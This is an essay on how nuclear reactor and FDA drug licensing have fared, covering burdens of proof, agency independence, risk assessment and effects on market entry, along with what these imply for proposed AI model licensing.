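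In late 1970 and early 1971, AEC researchers tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor core, nine inches long instead of the usual 144. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not prove that the real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep it from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress, partly because the news might delay licenses and weaken support for its breeder program. The agency had already diverted money from safety research on ordinary reactors to breeders.

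The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both developed and regulated reactors, which critics called a conflict of interest. In 1974, Congress split the AEC, giving reactor development to a new energy research agency and regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The NRC attributes its creation to this criticism. After the Arab oil embargo, however, President Nixon wanted a separate agency because he hoped it would license plants faster.

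The NRC was still suspected of favoring the industry after regulation was separated from the promotion of nuclear power. In 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run for six weeks past a deadline for inspecting parts of the reactor vessel's lid for cracks. When the company inspected the lid, it found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole into it. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had considered what an early shutdown would cost the company. The commissioners called that criticism unfair and said their staff had not known about the corrosion.

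The main AI bills of late 2026 would put the new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose central job is to promote American business. This would recreate, in a milder form, the conflict the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) faced in both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

### Settling more before construction

In response to cases like Seabrook, the NRC issued an alternative procedure on April 18, 1989, called Part 52 after its place in the federal rules. It separates questions that the two-step process had mixed together. An early site permit lets a company settle whether a location is suitable before it commits to building there. A design certification lets a manufacturer get a standard reactor design approved once, so that later applicants can use it without arguing about it again. A combined license covers both construction and operation.

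The combined license lists inspections and tests, with criteria that the finished plant must meet, such as a minimum flow of water from an emergency pump. U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires the NRC to find that the plant has met these criteria before the plant starts up. Opponents can get a hearing at that point only if they make an initial showing that the plant has failed or will fail to meet one of the criteria, and that the failure matters for safety. They can no longer challenge whether the design is good enough.

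This solves much of Douglas's problem, because the NRC judges the design before construction begins. It also requires the company to know much more at the start. According to Walker and Wellock, the commissioners, the staff and manufacturers argued for a long time about how complete a design had to be. They settled on an "essentially complete design", with more detail for the parts that matter most to safety. A company that wants to change an approved feature because of something it learns during construction may have to go back to the NRC.

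A project can still take many years when the licensing decision comes earlier. According to the NRC's timeline, the owners of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for combined licenses in 2008, and the reactors began operating in 2023 and 2024.

### Part 53

The NRC (2026) announced a third procedure, Part 53, on March 25, 2026, almost two years before its legal deadline. It took effect on April 29, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The older technical rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so a company with another design has to request exemptions from requirements that do not fit it. Part 53 works for any type of reactor. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) stresses that Part 53 is optional and less prescriptive than the older rules, which remain available.

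This freedom requires more analysis from applicants. They have to build detailed risk models and demonstrate that the design meets performance-based safety criteria, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. They can still choose between one-step and two-step licensing, since eCFR's *Subpart H—Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals* lists both the combined license and the older combination of a construction permit and an operating license.

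| Procedure | Before construction | Before operation |
|---|---|---|
| Part 50 (1956) | Construction permit, possibly with safety questions still open | Full safety finding and an operating license |
| Part 52 (1989) | Combined license, based on an essentially complete design | Finding that the plant meets the agreed criteria |
| Part 53 (2026) | Either of the above, for any type of reactor | The matching second step |

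The NRC has proposed letting applicants rely on earlier reviews and tests by the Energy and War Departments. A 2025 executive order prompted a sweeping revision of the agency's licensing rules, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank.

### Design-basis accidents and defense in depth

Under all three procedures, the applicant must show what would happen if something went wrong. In the traditional method, experts use their judgment to list "credible" accidents, called design-basis accidents, that the plant must be able to withstand without endangering the public. For each one, engineers assume bad conditions and calculate whether the safety systems would keep the fuel cool and the radioactive material inside. For decades the most important accident on the list was a break in a large pipe that feeds cooling water to the core.

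Because the list might be incomplete, regulators also require defense in depth. The NRC defines this as at least two independent and redundant layers of defense, so that safety never depends on a single layer, "no matter how robust", according to a definition reproduced by Lexaris, a legal monitoring site. A plant has backup pumps in case the main ones fail, and a thick containment building in case all the pumps fail.

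The layers help much less if one event can disable several of them. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 100 start attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if their power cables share a room, and a fire there disables both once in 1,000 attempts, both fail about 11 times in 10,000. In 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to a tray of cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

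The accident at Three Mile Island began with a relief valve that stuck open, a much smaller failure than the pipe break regulators had focused on. Operators misread the situation and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half of the core melted. The list of credible accidents had failed as a guide to what could go wrong, but the containment building held. The reactor contained 66 million curies of radioactive iodine, and fewer than 20 curies escaped.

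### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment tries to show with numbers how likely an accident is and whether another expensive backup system would help. Expert judgment about which accidents are credible does not show either. An analyst traces each sequence of failures that could melt the core and multiplies the probabilities of the failures in it. If a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation, and emergency cooling fails in one of every 100 such breaks, that sequence melts the core once in a million years. Adding up the results for all the sequences gives the plant's total frequency of core melts.

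The first large study of this kind, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT and published in 1975, found that nuclear power was much less risky than fires, dam failures or airplane crashes. Critics said it had missed many paths to an accident. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, under which a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident or from cancer. In practice, its staff use two simpler targets. Serious core damage should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large early release of radioactivity no more than once in 100,000 years. These targets guide the NRC's decisions, but meeting them does not by itself entitle a company to a license.

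A rate of one in 10,000 sounds very low for a single plant. A hundred reactors running for 40 years, however, add up to 4,000 reactor-years. If every plant exactly met the target, the chance of at least one damaged core in that time would be

1 − e^(−4,000/10,000) ≈ 33%.

The estimates are also uncertain. Walker and Wellock report that in the 1980s the NRC thought the true risk of a core melting could be ten times higher or lower than calculated. The chance of at least one damaged core in 40 years is about 98 percent at ten times the target rate and about 4 percent at a tenth of it.

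The NRC long treated risk calculations as a supplement to defense in depth. In 1995 it encouraged wider use of risk assessment, partly to identify rules that were stricter than necessary. Two years later it still required an extra spray system in a new Westinghouse design, although the calculations indicated that the plant was safe enough without it. Risk assessment depends on decades of records of how often pumps and valves fail, and AI developers have no comparable records of how models go wrong.

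### Reactor rules that an AI license could use

Several AI proposals include some form of staged permission. The Fermi reactor's license would have let it reach full power only in steps, with a public hearing at each one. The tiers four senators proposed in 2024 would similarly have let a developer offer a risky model to vetted customers first. *Certified Safe* adds a stage before training, much like a construction permit. Douglas's warning also applies to AI, since a developer that asks to release a model has already paid to train it. But the developer can often retrain a rejected model or add safeguards, while Shoreham's owner could not change its plant's location on Long Island.

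Design certification is harder to apply to AI. The NRC can certify a reactor design once because every reactor built to it will have the same pumps and containment. Since fine-tuning can change an approved AI model, certification would better suit the parts that stay the same, such as a datacenter's protections against theft.

Resident inspectors work at the plant every day and check whether the operator follows the rules. The AEC tried resident inspection at two sites. The NRC expanded it from 1977 and, after Three Mile Island, decided to station at least two inspectors at every plant. The FRONTIER Act's outside evaluators would have comparable access but would normally report only every six months. Even on-site inspectors can miss problems. At Davis-Besse, the NRC left inspector jobs unfilled for long periods, and the inspectors who were there failed to recognize how serious the corrosion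 was.

A reactor license can also change after the NRC grants it. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 703* (1954) has separate sections on modifying and revoking licenses. When an operator asks for an amendment, the NRC applies the relevant considerations for a first license. Operators may make smaller changes without asking if these do not raise the likelihood or consequences of an accident more than minimally. A similar rule for AI would partly answer the objection that companies update their models too often for officials to review every version. A developer could fix ordinary errors on its own and apply for an amendment when an update made the model noticeably better at, say, breaking into networks.

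The NRC may revoke a license if the company lied in its application, or if the agency learns something that would have justified refusing it. The same power over an AI license would be of little use once a model's weights were public.

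## Does a burden of proof on the applicant last?

Drug companies still have to prove that a new medicine works, as Congress first required in 1962, and reactor owners still have to make the case for a reactor's safety, as they did in 1954. Supporters of AI licensing can argue from this record that although many laws restraining an industry weaken when the public loses interest, a burden of proof on the applicant may give the industry itself a reason to keep the law working.

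### The durability argument

Suppose Congress requires a license for frontier models, and a later Congress cuts the licensing agency's staff in half. Applications pile up, and since the default is no release, no new model can be released. This hurts developers, so they ask for an agency with enough staff to decide on their applications. They also have to keep testing their models, because an application without evidence fails even at an understaffed agency. After some years, developers have staff who know how to pass a review and customers who expect approved models, so they defend the license when a politician proposes to abolish it.

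If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, as under the FRONTIER Act, the same cut helps the developer, because the agency may be unable to make the case for blocking the model.

The argument explains why companies would not want the agency to be underfunded. But a company can also try to get its product approved sooner by pressing Congress or the agency to accept less evidence, or the president to appoint friendlier officials. The duty to prove safety could stay in the statute for decades while the proof required became weaker and the officials judging it became less independent.

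### Agencies without enough staff

The FDA's recent troubles fit the first part of the argument. The Trump administration laid off about 3,500 of the agency's employees in 2025, and others retired early. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the FDA still had more than 1,000 vacancies that November and that drug developers were having a harder time with the agency. But the cuts did not let any company sell an unreviewed drug. When much of the federal government shut down for 43 days in the fall of 2025, the FDA could not accept new applications that required a fee.

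A shortage of agency staff does let some products be sold without the required proof. Sellers who ignore the law are less likely to get caught, and in 2006 the FDA estimated that about 2 percent of American prescriptions were for drugs it had never approved. Drugs already on sale can also stay there while they wait for review, as happened in the efficacy review that began in 1966.

Drug companies have paid to prevent delays. In the late 1980s the FDA typically took more than two years to review a new drug. Companies had long opposed review fees, but they accepted them in 1992 after Congress guaranteed that the money would add to the agency's budget and the FDA agreed to deadlines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Fees now pay for about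 two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

Companies paid fees so that the FDA could decide quickly, which doesn't ensure that it decides well. The fee law expires every five years, next in September 2027, and before each renewal the industry and the FDA negotiate the agency's goals. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis, but if it is right, reviewers under time pressure sometimes approved drugs they would otherwise have questioned further.

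### How much proof a drug needs

Since 1992 Congress and the FDA have often reduced the evidence that companies must supply, while leaving the burden of proof on them. The first big change, accelerated approval, came after AIDS patients demanded faster access to experimental drugs. It lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor size, that predicts a benefit without measuring it directly. The company then runs a confirmatory trial, as BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains.

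The trial meant to confirm a drug's benefit may not finish until years after approval. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In December 2022, Congress tightened the rules by letting the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. This helps only when a company uses the accelerated route. Most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, based on surrogate endpoints, according to a study covered in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

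A 1997 law let the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence", which could come from animal studies or a related disease. Companies gradually made this the usual route. BioPharma Dive reports that in 2020 more than half of the 49 new medicines had only one pivotal trial, the kind meant to settle whether a drug works. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the number of studies behind each new drug fell steadily after 2016, and that from 2017 the most common number was one.

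In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and the head of its vaccine and biologics center, Vinay Prasad, made one pivotal trial the agency's default for drug approval. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) puts the chance that a single trial wrongly favors a useless drug at 250 in 10,000, and the chance that two trials both do so at about 6 in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025). Prasad and Makary argue that this difference matters less than it seems, because companies now understand a drug's biology before they test it and rarely run trials of inert substances.

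How much it matters depends on how many of the drugs work. The table assumes 1,000 drugs and trials that detect a working drug 90 percent of the time.

| Drugs that work | Trials required | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 | Two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| 500 | One | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 500 | Two | 405 | 0.3 | 0.1% |

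If half the drugs work, a second trial keeps out 12 useless drugs and also rejects 45 good ones. The 58 percent success rate in phase 3 suggests this case is closer to reality than the one with 100 working drugs. That supports Prasad and Makary's position. Confirmatory evidence would reduce the errors further. But the table's figures are for well-designed trials, and a second trial can also expose a flaw in the first.

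Former officials were divided. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Robert Califf, a former commissioner, said the approach was reasonable but that a journal article was too short to explain it. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked whether Makary and Prasad had consulted anyone. Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran the FDA's drug center in 2025, said the change and the way the agency announced it had contributed to his departure.

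The new default is also easy to reverse. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *One and Done* that it changes policy but not the statute. The International Bar Association's *FDA's Departure from conventional policymaking procedures* argues that the FDA should have adopted it through formal guidance with public comment. In July, Makary's temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, told a member of Congress that certain policies announced in journals were not official. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* reports that these policies concerned cancer cell therapies and a new route for rare-disease treatments, so the one-trial policy apparently survived. On December 3, a columnist in Clinical Supply Leader was still advising companies to plan around it.

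The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets patients with life-threatening diseases take a drug that has finished only phase 1 trials without the FDA's permission, if they have run out of approved treatments and the company agrees. The act did not lower the FDA's standard for approval, and a company still cannot put such a drug on general sale. It has had little effect, partly because the FDA already allowed about 99 percent of requests to use experimental drugs in this way.

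### Whether drug companies defend the rule

Drug companies have defended the FDA against threats to its overall authority. In April 2023 a federal judge in Texas suspended the approval of mifepristone, an abortion drug that had been on the market since 2000. Hundreds of executives, including the head of Pfizer, signed a letter condemning the ruling because they feared that judges could overturn any approval. They were protecting the value of the approvals they already had, which doesn't mean they wanted to keep having to prove new drugs effective.

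The fate of Jim O'Neill's proposal comes closer to testing the burden itself. In 2014 O'Neill, an investor and former health official, suggested letting companies sell a drug once they had shown it was safe and prove later that it worked. Donald Trump considered him for FDA commissioner after the 2016 election, but many drug executives preferred the more conventional Scott Gottlieb, who got the job. Insurers and doctors rely on the FDA's finding that a drug works, so a company that has already paid for its trials would lose something if the FDA stopped making that finding. One industry expert told Al-Faruque that the FDA and drug companies would both suffer if the one-trial policy let unsafe drugs through.

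That interest has not kept the agency independent. The law firm Skadden wrote in *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) that the White House was unlikely to disengage from FDA policy under Diamantas, who had close ties to the administration. Trump nominated a permanent commissioner in August. But Sara Brenner again became acting commissioner on December 1, and some analysts now expect the agency to have no full-time head for the rest of Trump's term, according to Gardner (2026) in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*. The FDA also began offering vouchers in 2025 that promise a decision within one or two months on drugs that serve national priorities. Waiting is expensive because companies cannot sell a drug until it is approved, so officials who control the vouchers have a valuable favor to give.

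### The pressure on reactor licensing

Congress changed the NRC's incentives first. The ADVANCE Act, which the Senate passed 88 to 2 and President Biden signed in July 2024, called for more efficient licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service. The act also cut the hourly fees for advanced reactor applicants by more than half. The NRC also rewrote its mission statement to recognize its role in enabling nuclear technology, according to the agency's account, *NRC Marks One Year of Modernization Under Presidential Order*.

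Trump went further with Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025, which set a limit of 18 months for a decision on a new reactor and one year for a decision on keeping an old one running. According to PolicyRisk, a regulatory tracking site, caps on the fees the NRC can collect enforce these deadlines. If the NRC missed a deadline, it would lose money, but the reactor would still need a license. The penalty for delay was much more severe under the 1938 drug law, because the FDA lost its chance to refuse a drug if it was late.

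The order also gave the NRC 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to finish rewriting its rules. In March the agency said it was on target, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By late May it had finished five rules and proposed seven, out of a planned 27, the society reported in *Nuclear EOs* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which uses the NRC's own dates, showed in September that more than a dozen final rules would come only in 2027, after the deadline. They include the rules most likely to change how safe a reactor has to be, namely the main overhaul of reactor licensing and siting, due on February 26, and new radiation protection rules, due on February 17.

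Most of what the NRC finished this fall concerned procedure. Under a hearing rule announced on October 30, it aims to settle most license disputes in about a year and the simplest in six months, partly by starting hearings before its staff finish their technical review. The rule does not change the standards for a license, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

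A rule announced on November 12 narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who had doubted the Fermi reactor. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman supports the change. A reactor like Fermi would still get a full review, but a plant of an ordinary type, like the one where the Three Mile Island accident happened, might not.

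Reactor developers can partly avoid the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by going through the Energy Department, which can authorize demonstration reactors without an NRC license. The president ordered the NRC not to revisit risks that the department had already addressed. *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, the NRC rule that carries out this order, is less permissive than the order itself. A company that wants to sell power commercially may cite the earlier authorization, but it must explain how that authorization satisfies NRC rules and address any change in design, site or hazards. The burden stays on the company, though some of its evidence will come from a department that promotes reactors. An AI law would have a similar weakness if it let the Defense Department clear models that developers could then offer to the public.

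The nuclear industry did not defend the strict old rules. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, wrote in *A Game Plan for Safety and Efficiency at the NRC* that the order called for many of the reforms the industry had been proposing. The institute also urged the NRC to grant exemptions while it was still writing the new rules, and insisted that none of its recommendations would lower safety standards. Researchers at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy think the NRC has sped up construction permits without reducing rigor. The coming rules will be a harder test of whether the agency can move faster and stay as rigorous.

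Some of the NRC's allies worry more about its independence. Trump fired a Democratic commissioner, and the White House now reviews the agency's decisions. Both moves led a senior House Democrat to threaten to withhold support for new nuclear bills, according to *House Panel Approves Roster Of Nuclear Energy Bills* (Portuondo, 2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which favors faster licensing, calls the NRC's independence essential to the reputation of American reactor exports.

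| As of December 2026 | Drugs | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Legal burden of proof | Still on the company | Still on the company |
| If the agency does nothing | No general sale | No operation, even after the 18-month deadline |
| Strictness | One pivotal trial by default, where two were once the norm | Same "adequate protection" standard, with radiation rules under revision |
| Independence | Acting commissioners and White House influence | A fired commissioner and White House review of decisions |

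The president's changes may not last either. A bill to write the 18-month deadline into law is still in committee, according to the investment firm Nucleation Capital, so a later president could revoke the deadline.

### When the government has to prove harm

In 1976 the Toxic Substances Control Act let about 62,000 industrial chemicals stay on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showed an unreasonable risk. A company with a new chemical had to give the EPA 90 days' notice and could then start making it if the agency did not act. The law did not require safety tests. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported an EPA estimate that only about 15 percent of these notices included health or safety test data. The EPA could order tests, but it usually had to show first that a chemical might be dangerous, which was difficult without tests.

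The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most products containing asbestos, which causes cancer and lung disease. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or between $2.2 million and $5.4 million a life. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the agency to choose the least burdensome adequate rule, and the court held that the EPA had not properly considered milder ones. The court also objected to spending $200 million to $300 million on banning certain products to save about seven lives.

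In its first 40 years under the act, the EPA restricted five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, about one for every 12,000 on the original list. In 2016, Congress removed the "least burdensome" test and made it easier for the EPA to order studies. Companies also may no longer make a new chemical until the EPA has reached a finding on it. The agency completed rules on five existing chemicals in 2024 alone, including the last type of asbestos still imported into the United States, though companies have challenged several of the rules in court. Manufacturers of new chemicals have complained about the EPA's backlog, as the durability argument predicts.

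The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 also puts the burden on the government, requiring the FDA to show that a supplement presents a significant or unreasonable risk before removing it as unsafe. Ephedra, a plant that companies sold for weight loss, contains stimulants that can raise blood pressure and disturb the heart's rhythm. The FDA proposed dose limits in 1997 but withdrew them in 2000, after the GAO criticized the evidence. Metabolife, the best-known seller, had received more than 14,000 complaints about its product but did not give them to the FDA until 2002. After a professional baseball player died in 2003, the FDA banned ephedra supplements in 2004, and the ban survived its final appeal in 2006.

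These cases weaken part of the durability argument. The original chemicals law lasted 40 years, and the supplements law has lasted 32 and is defended by the supplement industry. Companies tend to defend whatever rule they have adapted to, so the survival of the drug and reactor licenses is not by itself evidence that a burden on the applicant is unusually durable. Companies' behavior under each law is better evidence. Drug makers ran trials, while most makers of new chemicals submitted no test data and Metabolife did not disclose the complaints it received.

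### Disasters, reputation and the courts

Public disasters may explain much of the drug law's survival. The deaths of 1937 and the thalidomide scandal led to the law's two main expansions. After Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, Congress gave the FDA more power over drugs already on sale. But a disaster can also loosen a rule, as AIDS did when patients were dying before trials could finish. Harm from ephedra led to a ban on one ingredient but didn't change the burden of proof for other supplements.

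Carpenter offers another explanation in his 2010 history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power*. He argues that the agency's power comes largely from its reputation among doctors, scientists, companies and legislators for protecting patients and knowing its science. By his account, FDA officials were already weighing whether drugs worked before the 1962 law required them to. Companies complied with demands that went beyond the statute because they feared and respected the agency. If Carpenter is right, a new AI regulator could have the FDA's legal powers and still get much less cooperation, at least at first.

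Reputation can't explain everything, though. The FDA struggled for years to restrict ephedra but could refuse a new drug with weak trials, and the legal burden accounted for much of that difference. The EPA's record before and after 2016 also suggests that the burden matters, but less clearly, because Congress gave the agency deadlines and new fees that same year.

Licensing requirements can also be abolished even when established firms support them. Until 1978, an American airline needed a federal certificate to serve a new interstate route and had to show that the public needed the service. Most large airlines defended that system, but Congress abolished it. The separate safety certificates for aircraft survived, apparently because politicians found it much harder to remove a license that prevented crashes than one that kept fares high.

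Courts helped the drug regulator by refusing to give every company a hearing. Some of that help may now be harder to get. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. The decision didn't end deference to an agency's factual findings. It also allows Congress to give an agency discretion deliberately with a word such as "appropriate", and the phrase "adequate protection" may well qualify too.

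The old doctrine explains little of the difference between drugs and chemicals. The FDA won the Panalba and Hynson rulings in 1970 and 1973, before the doctrine existed, and the EPA lost its asbestos ban while the doctrine was in force. A court defeat also has different effects under the two kinds of law. Most asbestos products could stay on the market after the EPA lost. If the FDA loses a case over a drug it has refused, as it did against Edison Pharmaceutical in 1975, the loss usually leads to another hearing, and the company still can't sell the drug while it waits.

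## Does licensing protect established firms?

A drug awaiting approval cannot compete with drugs already on sale, and critics of AI licensing expect the same to happen with models. A license costs a small company about as much as a large one, but the large company can spread the cost over more sales and earn money from its existing products while it waits. Established firms would then face fewer rivals, and might support licensing for that reason.

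The argument that licensing protects established firms combines three claims that need separate evidence: that licensing reduces entry by new firms, that established firms profit as a result, and that they brought about the rule. A license could discourage newcomers and still cost established firms more than they gain. Established firms could also profit from a rule they fought.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

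The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry, because limits on entry keep profits with existing firms, whereas a cash subsidy attracts new competitors who take a share of it. He noted that the federal airline regulator had not allowed a new major airline since 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies had also steadily fallen, even though their freight grew and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year.

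Those agencies could turn a company away because they thought the market had enough competitors. The FDA has to approve even the tenth drug for a disease if it is safe and works. An AI license based only on danger would likewise set no limit on the number of developers, so any protection for established firms would have to come from the cost and delay of applying.

Stigler also noticed that small firms often get more from politicians than their size would suggest. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent. The revenue and spending thresholds in the FRONTIER Act fit that pattern.

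Fifty years later Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at the University of Chicago, wrote in ProMarket (2021) that the theory does a poor job of explaining how regulation begins, because industries often oppose new rules. Another ProMarket essay calls Stigler's line about industries acquiring regulation an overclaim. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman holds the more modest view that a rule can improve health or safety and still favor large firms, which can more easily afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective.

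The 1962 drug amendments began as an attack on drug companies' prices and patents, so it is hard to argue that those companies secured the law for their own benefit. The law may still have helped the largest of them.

### The fall in new drugs after 1962

Companies introduced an average of 42 new drugs a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In a 1973 study, Peltzman tried to measure how much of this fall the 1962 amendments had caused. He used figures such as prescriptions and spending on doctors to estimate how the number of new drugs had followed demand before 1962, then projected that relationship forward. He attributed the whole gap between his forecast and the actual number to the law.

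Peltzman's method counts the effects of anything else that changed around 1962 as effects of the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas listed several other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). Researchers might have been running out of easy discoveries. Companies might have adopted better, more expensive safety tests even without the law. Thalidomide had also made doctors and companies more cautious. One economist told Congress that companies would have investigated fewer adventurous drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

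To separate the law's effect from the effects of these other causes, Grabowski and his colleagues compared the United States with Britain. In 1963 Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs before they were sold, but it did not require proof that they worked until 1971. Scarcer discoveries and fear of another thalidomide should have affected both countries. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced at home for every $10 million it had spent on research, in 1963 dollars.

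| Years | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 1962–66 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1966–70 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 1970–74 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell by a factor of about six in the United States and three in Britain, which suggests that something specific to the United States roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. After further statistical tests, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that regulation had multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase.

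They tried to keep their estimate conservative by treating Britain's entire decline before 1971 as unrelated to regulation. British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so the American law may have lowered British productivity too. But their British figures cover only two years before 1962, which is weak evidence of a trend. Their estimate is more believable than Peltzman's mainly because it allows for other causes.

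The FDA replied that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant. Peltzman had already examined ratings by hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association, which suggested that, both before and after 1962, fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective. The efficacy study of the late 1960s gave older drugs much worse ratings, but it assessed the evidence for each claim on the label, not whether doctors found the drug useful.

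The study's sales figures suggest that established products gained, though none of this evidence shows whether new companies suffered more than old ones. Drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 earned 20 percent of all prescription drug sales, while those introduced between 1967 and 1971 earned only 5.5 percent. Older products' share of the market therefore rose from 80 percent to about 94 percent. However, many of the missing new drugs would have come from the companies that sold the old ones.

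### Large and small drug companies

In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Lacy Glenn Thomas (1990) later grouped American drug companies by research budget, again using British trends for comparison. He found that FDA rules caused "devastating reductions in research productivity" at smaller companies. The largest companies lost only a little productivity, and they gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost in research. This is the best evidence from drug regulation that established firms can profit from approval rules. Thomas wrote only that they "apparently" benefited, and his result does not show that they had wanted the law.

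An agency can also favor established firms without meaning to. Daniel Carpenter showed this with a mathematical model in his 2004 paper *Protection without Capture*. In the model, a regulator that learns about companies from their past applications and responds to pressure from patients can favor older and larger producers even if no company has influenced it.

More recent evidence comes from generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan found that more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell after the government lowered regulatory barriers for generics in 2017. He also estimated that easier copying discourages companies from inventing new drugs, but that this loss is smaller than the gain to consumers.

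Biotechnology is a counterexample. Since the 1970s thousands of start-ups have entered the drug industry despite its expensive approval system. Many avoid paying for the largest trials by licensing a drug or selling themselves to a bigger company, which finishes the trials and applies to the FDA. For example, Genentech worked out how to make human insulin in bacteria, and Eli Lilly brought it to market in 1982. BioNTech designed its COVID-19 vaccine and relied on Pfizer to run the main trial.

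These start-ups show that requiring approval does not stop newcomers from inventing drugs. They are weaker evidence that newcomers can displace established firms, since a large company often ends up selling the product, and Roche now owns Genentech.

An AI start-up would find this route harder. A patent lets a biotechnology company show its molecule to a buyer without losing control of it, and each phase of trials gives the buyer more evidence of what the drug is worth. An AI company's best idea is often a training method, which a large developer could copy once it understood how the method worked. AI start-ups already depend on large companies for money and computing power, as OpenAI has on Microsoft and Anthropic has on Amazon and Google. An expensive license would give them another reason to seek such a partner.

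### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for devices

Medical devices allow a more direct test, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types and not for others. It sorts devices into three classes by risk. A company with a high-risk Class III device usually needs clinical evidence, and the approval process costs $75 million on average. A company with a moderate-risk Class II device usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million. Both figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies.

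In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, and compared them with similar types that it did not reclassify. The number of companies submitting their first device of any kind rose by 600 percent, though only from 0.1 to about 0.7 a year for each device type. Innovation increased most among smaller companies with little experience of the FDA.

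Established device makers also took advantage of the easier rules, and the number entering a reclassified market rose fivefold. In an earlier version of the study, which Matthew Fiedler discussed in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, newcomers made only about 30 percent of the additional devices. Strict review had therefore kept established companies out of one another's markets as well as keeping newcomers out.

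When the FDA moved other devices from Class II to Class I, the least regulated category, prices for outpatient procedures that used them fell by 32 percent. This suggests that weaker competition had raised prices for patients and insurers, although part of the earlier price may have covered compliance costs rather than profit.

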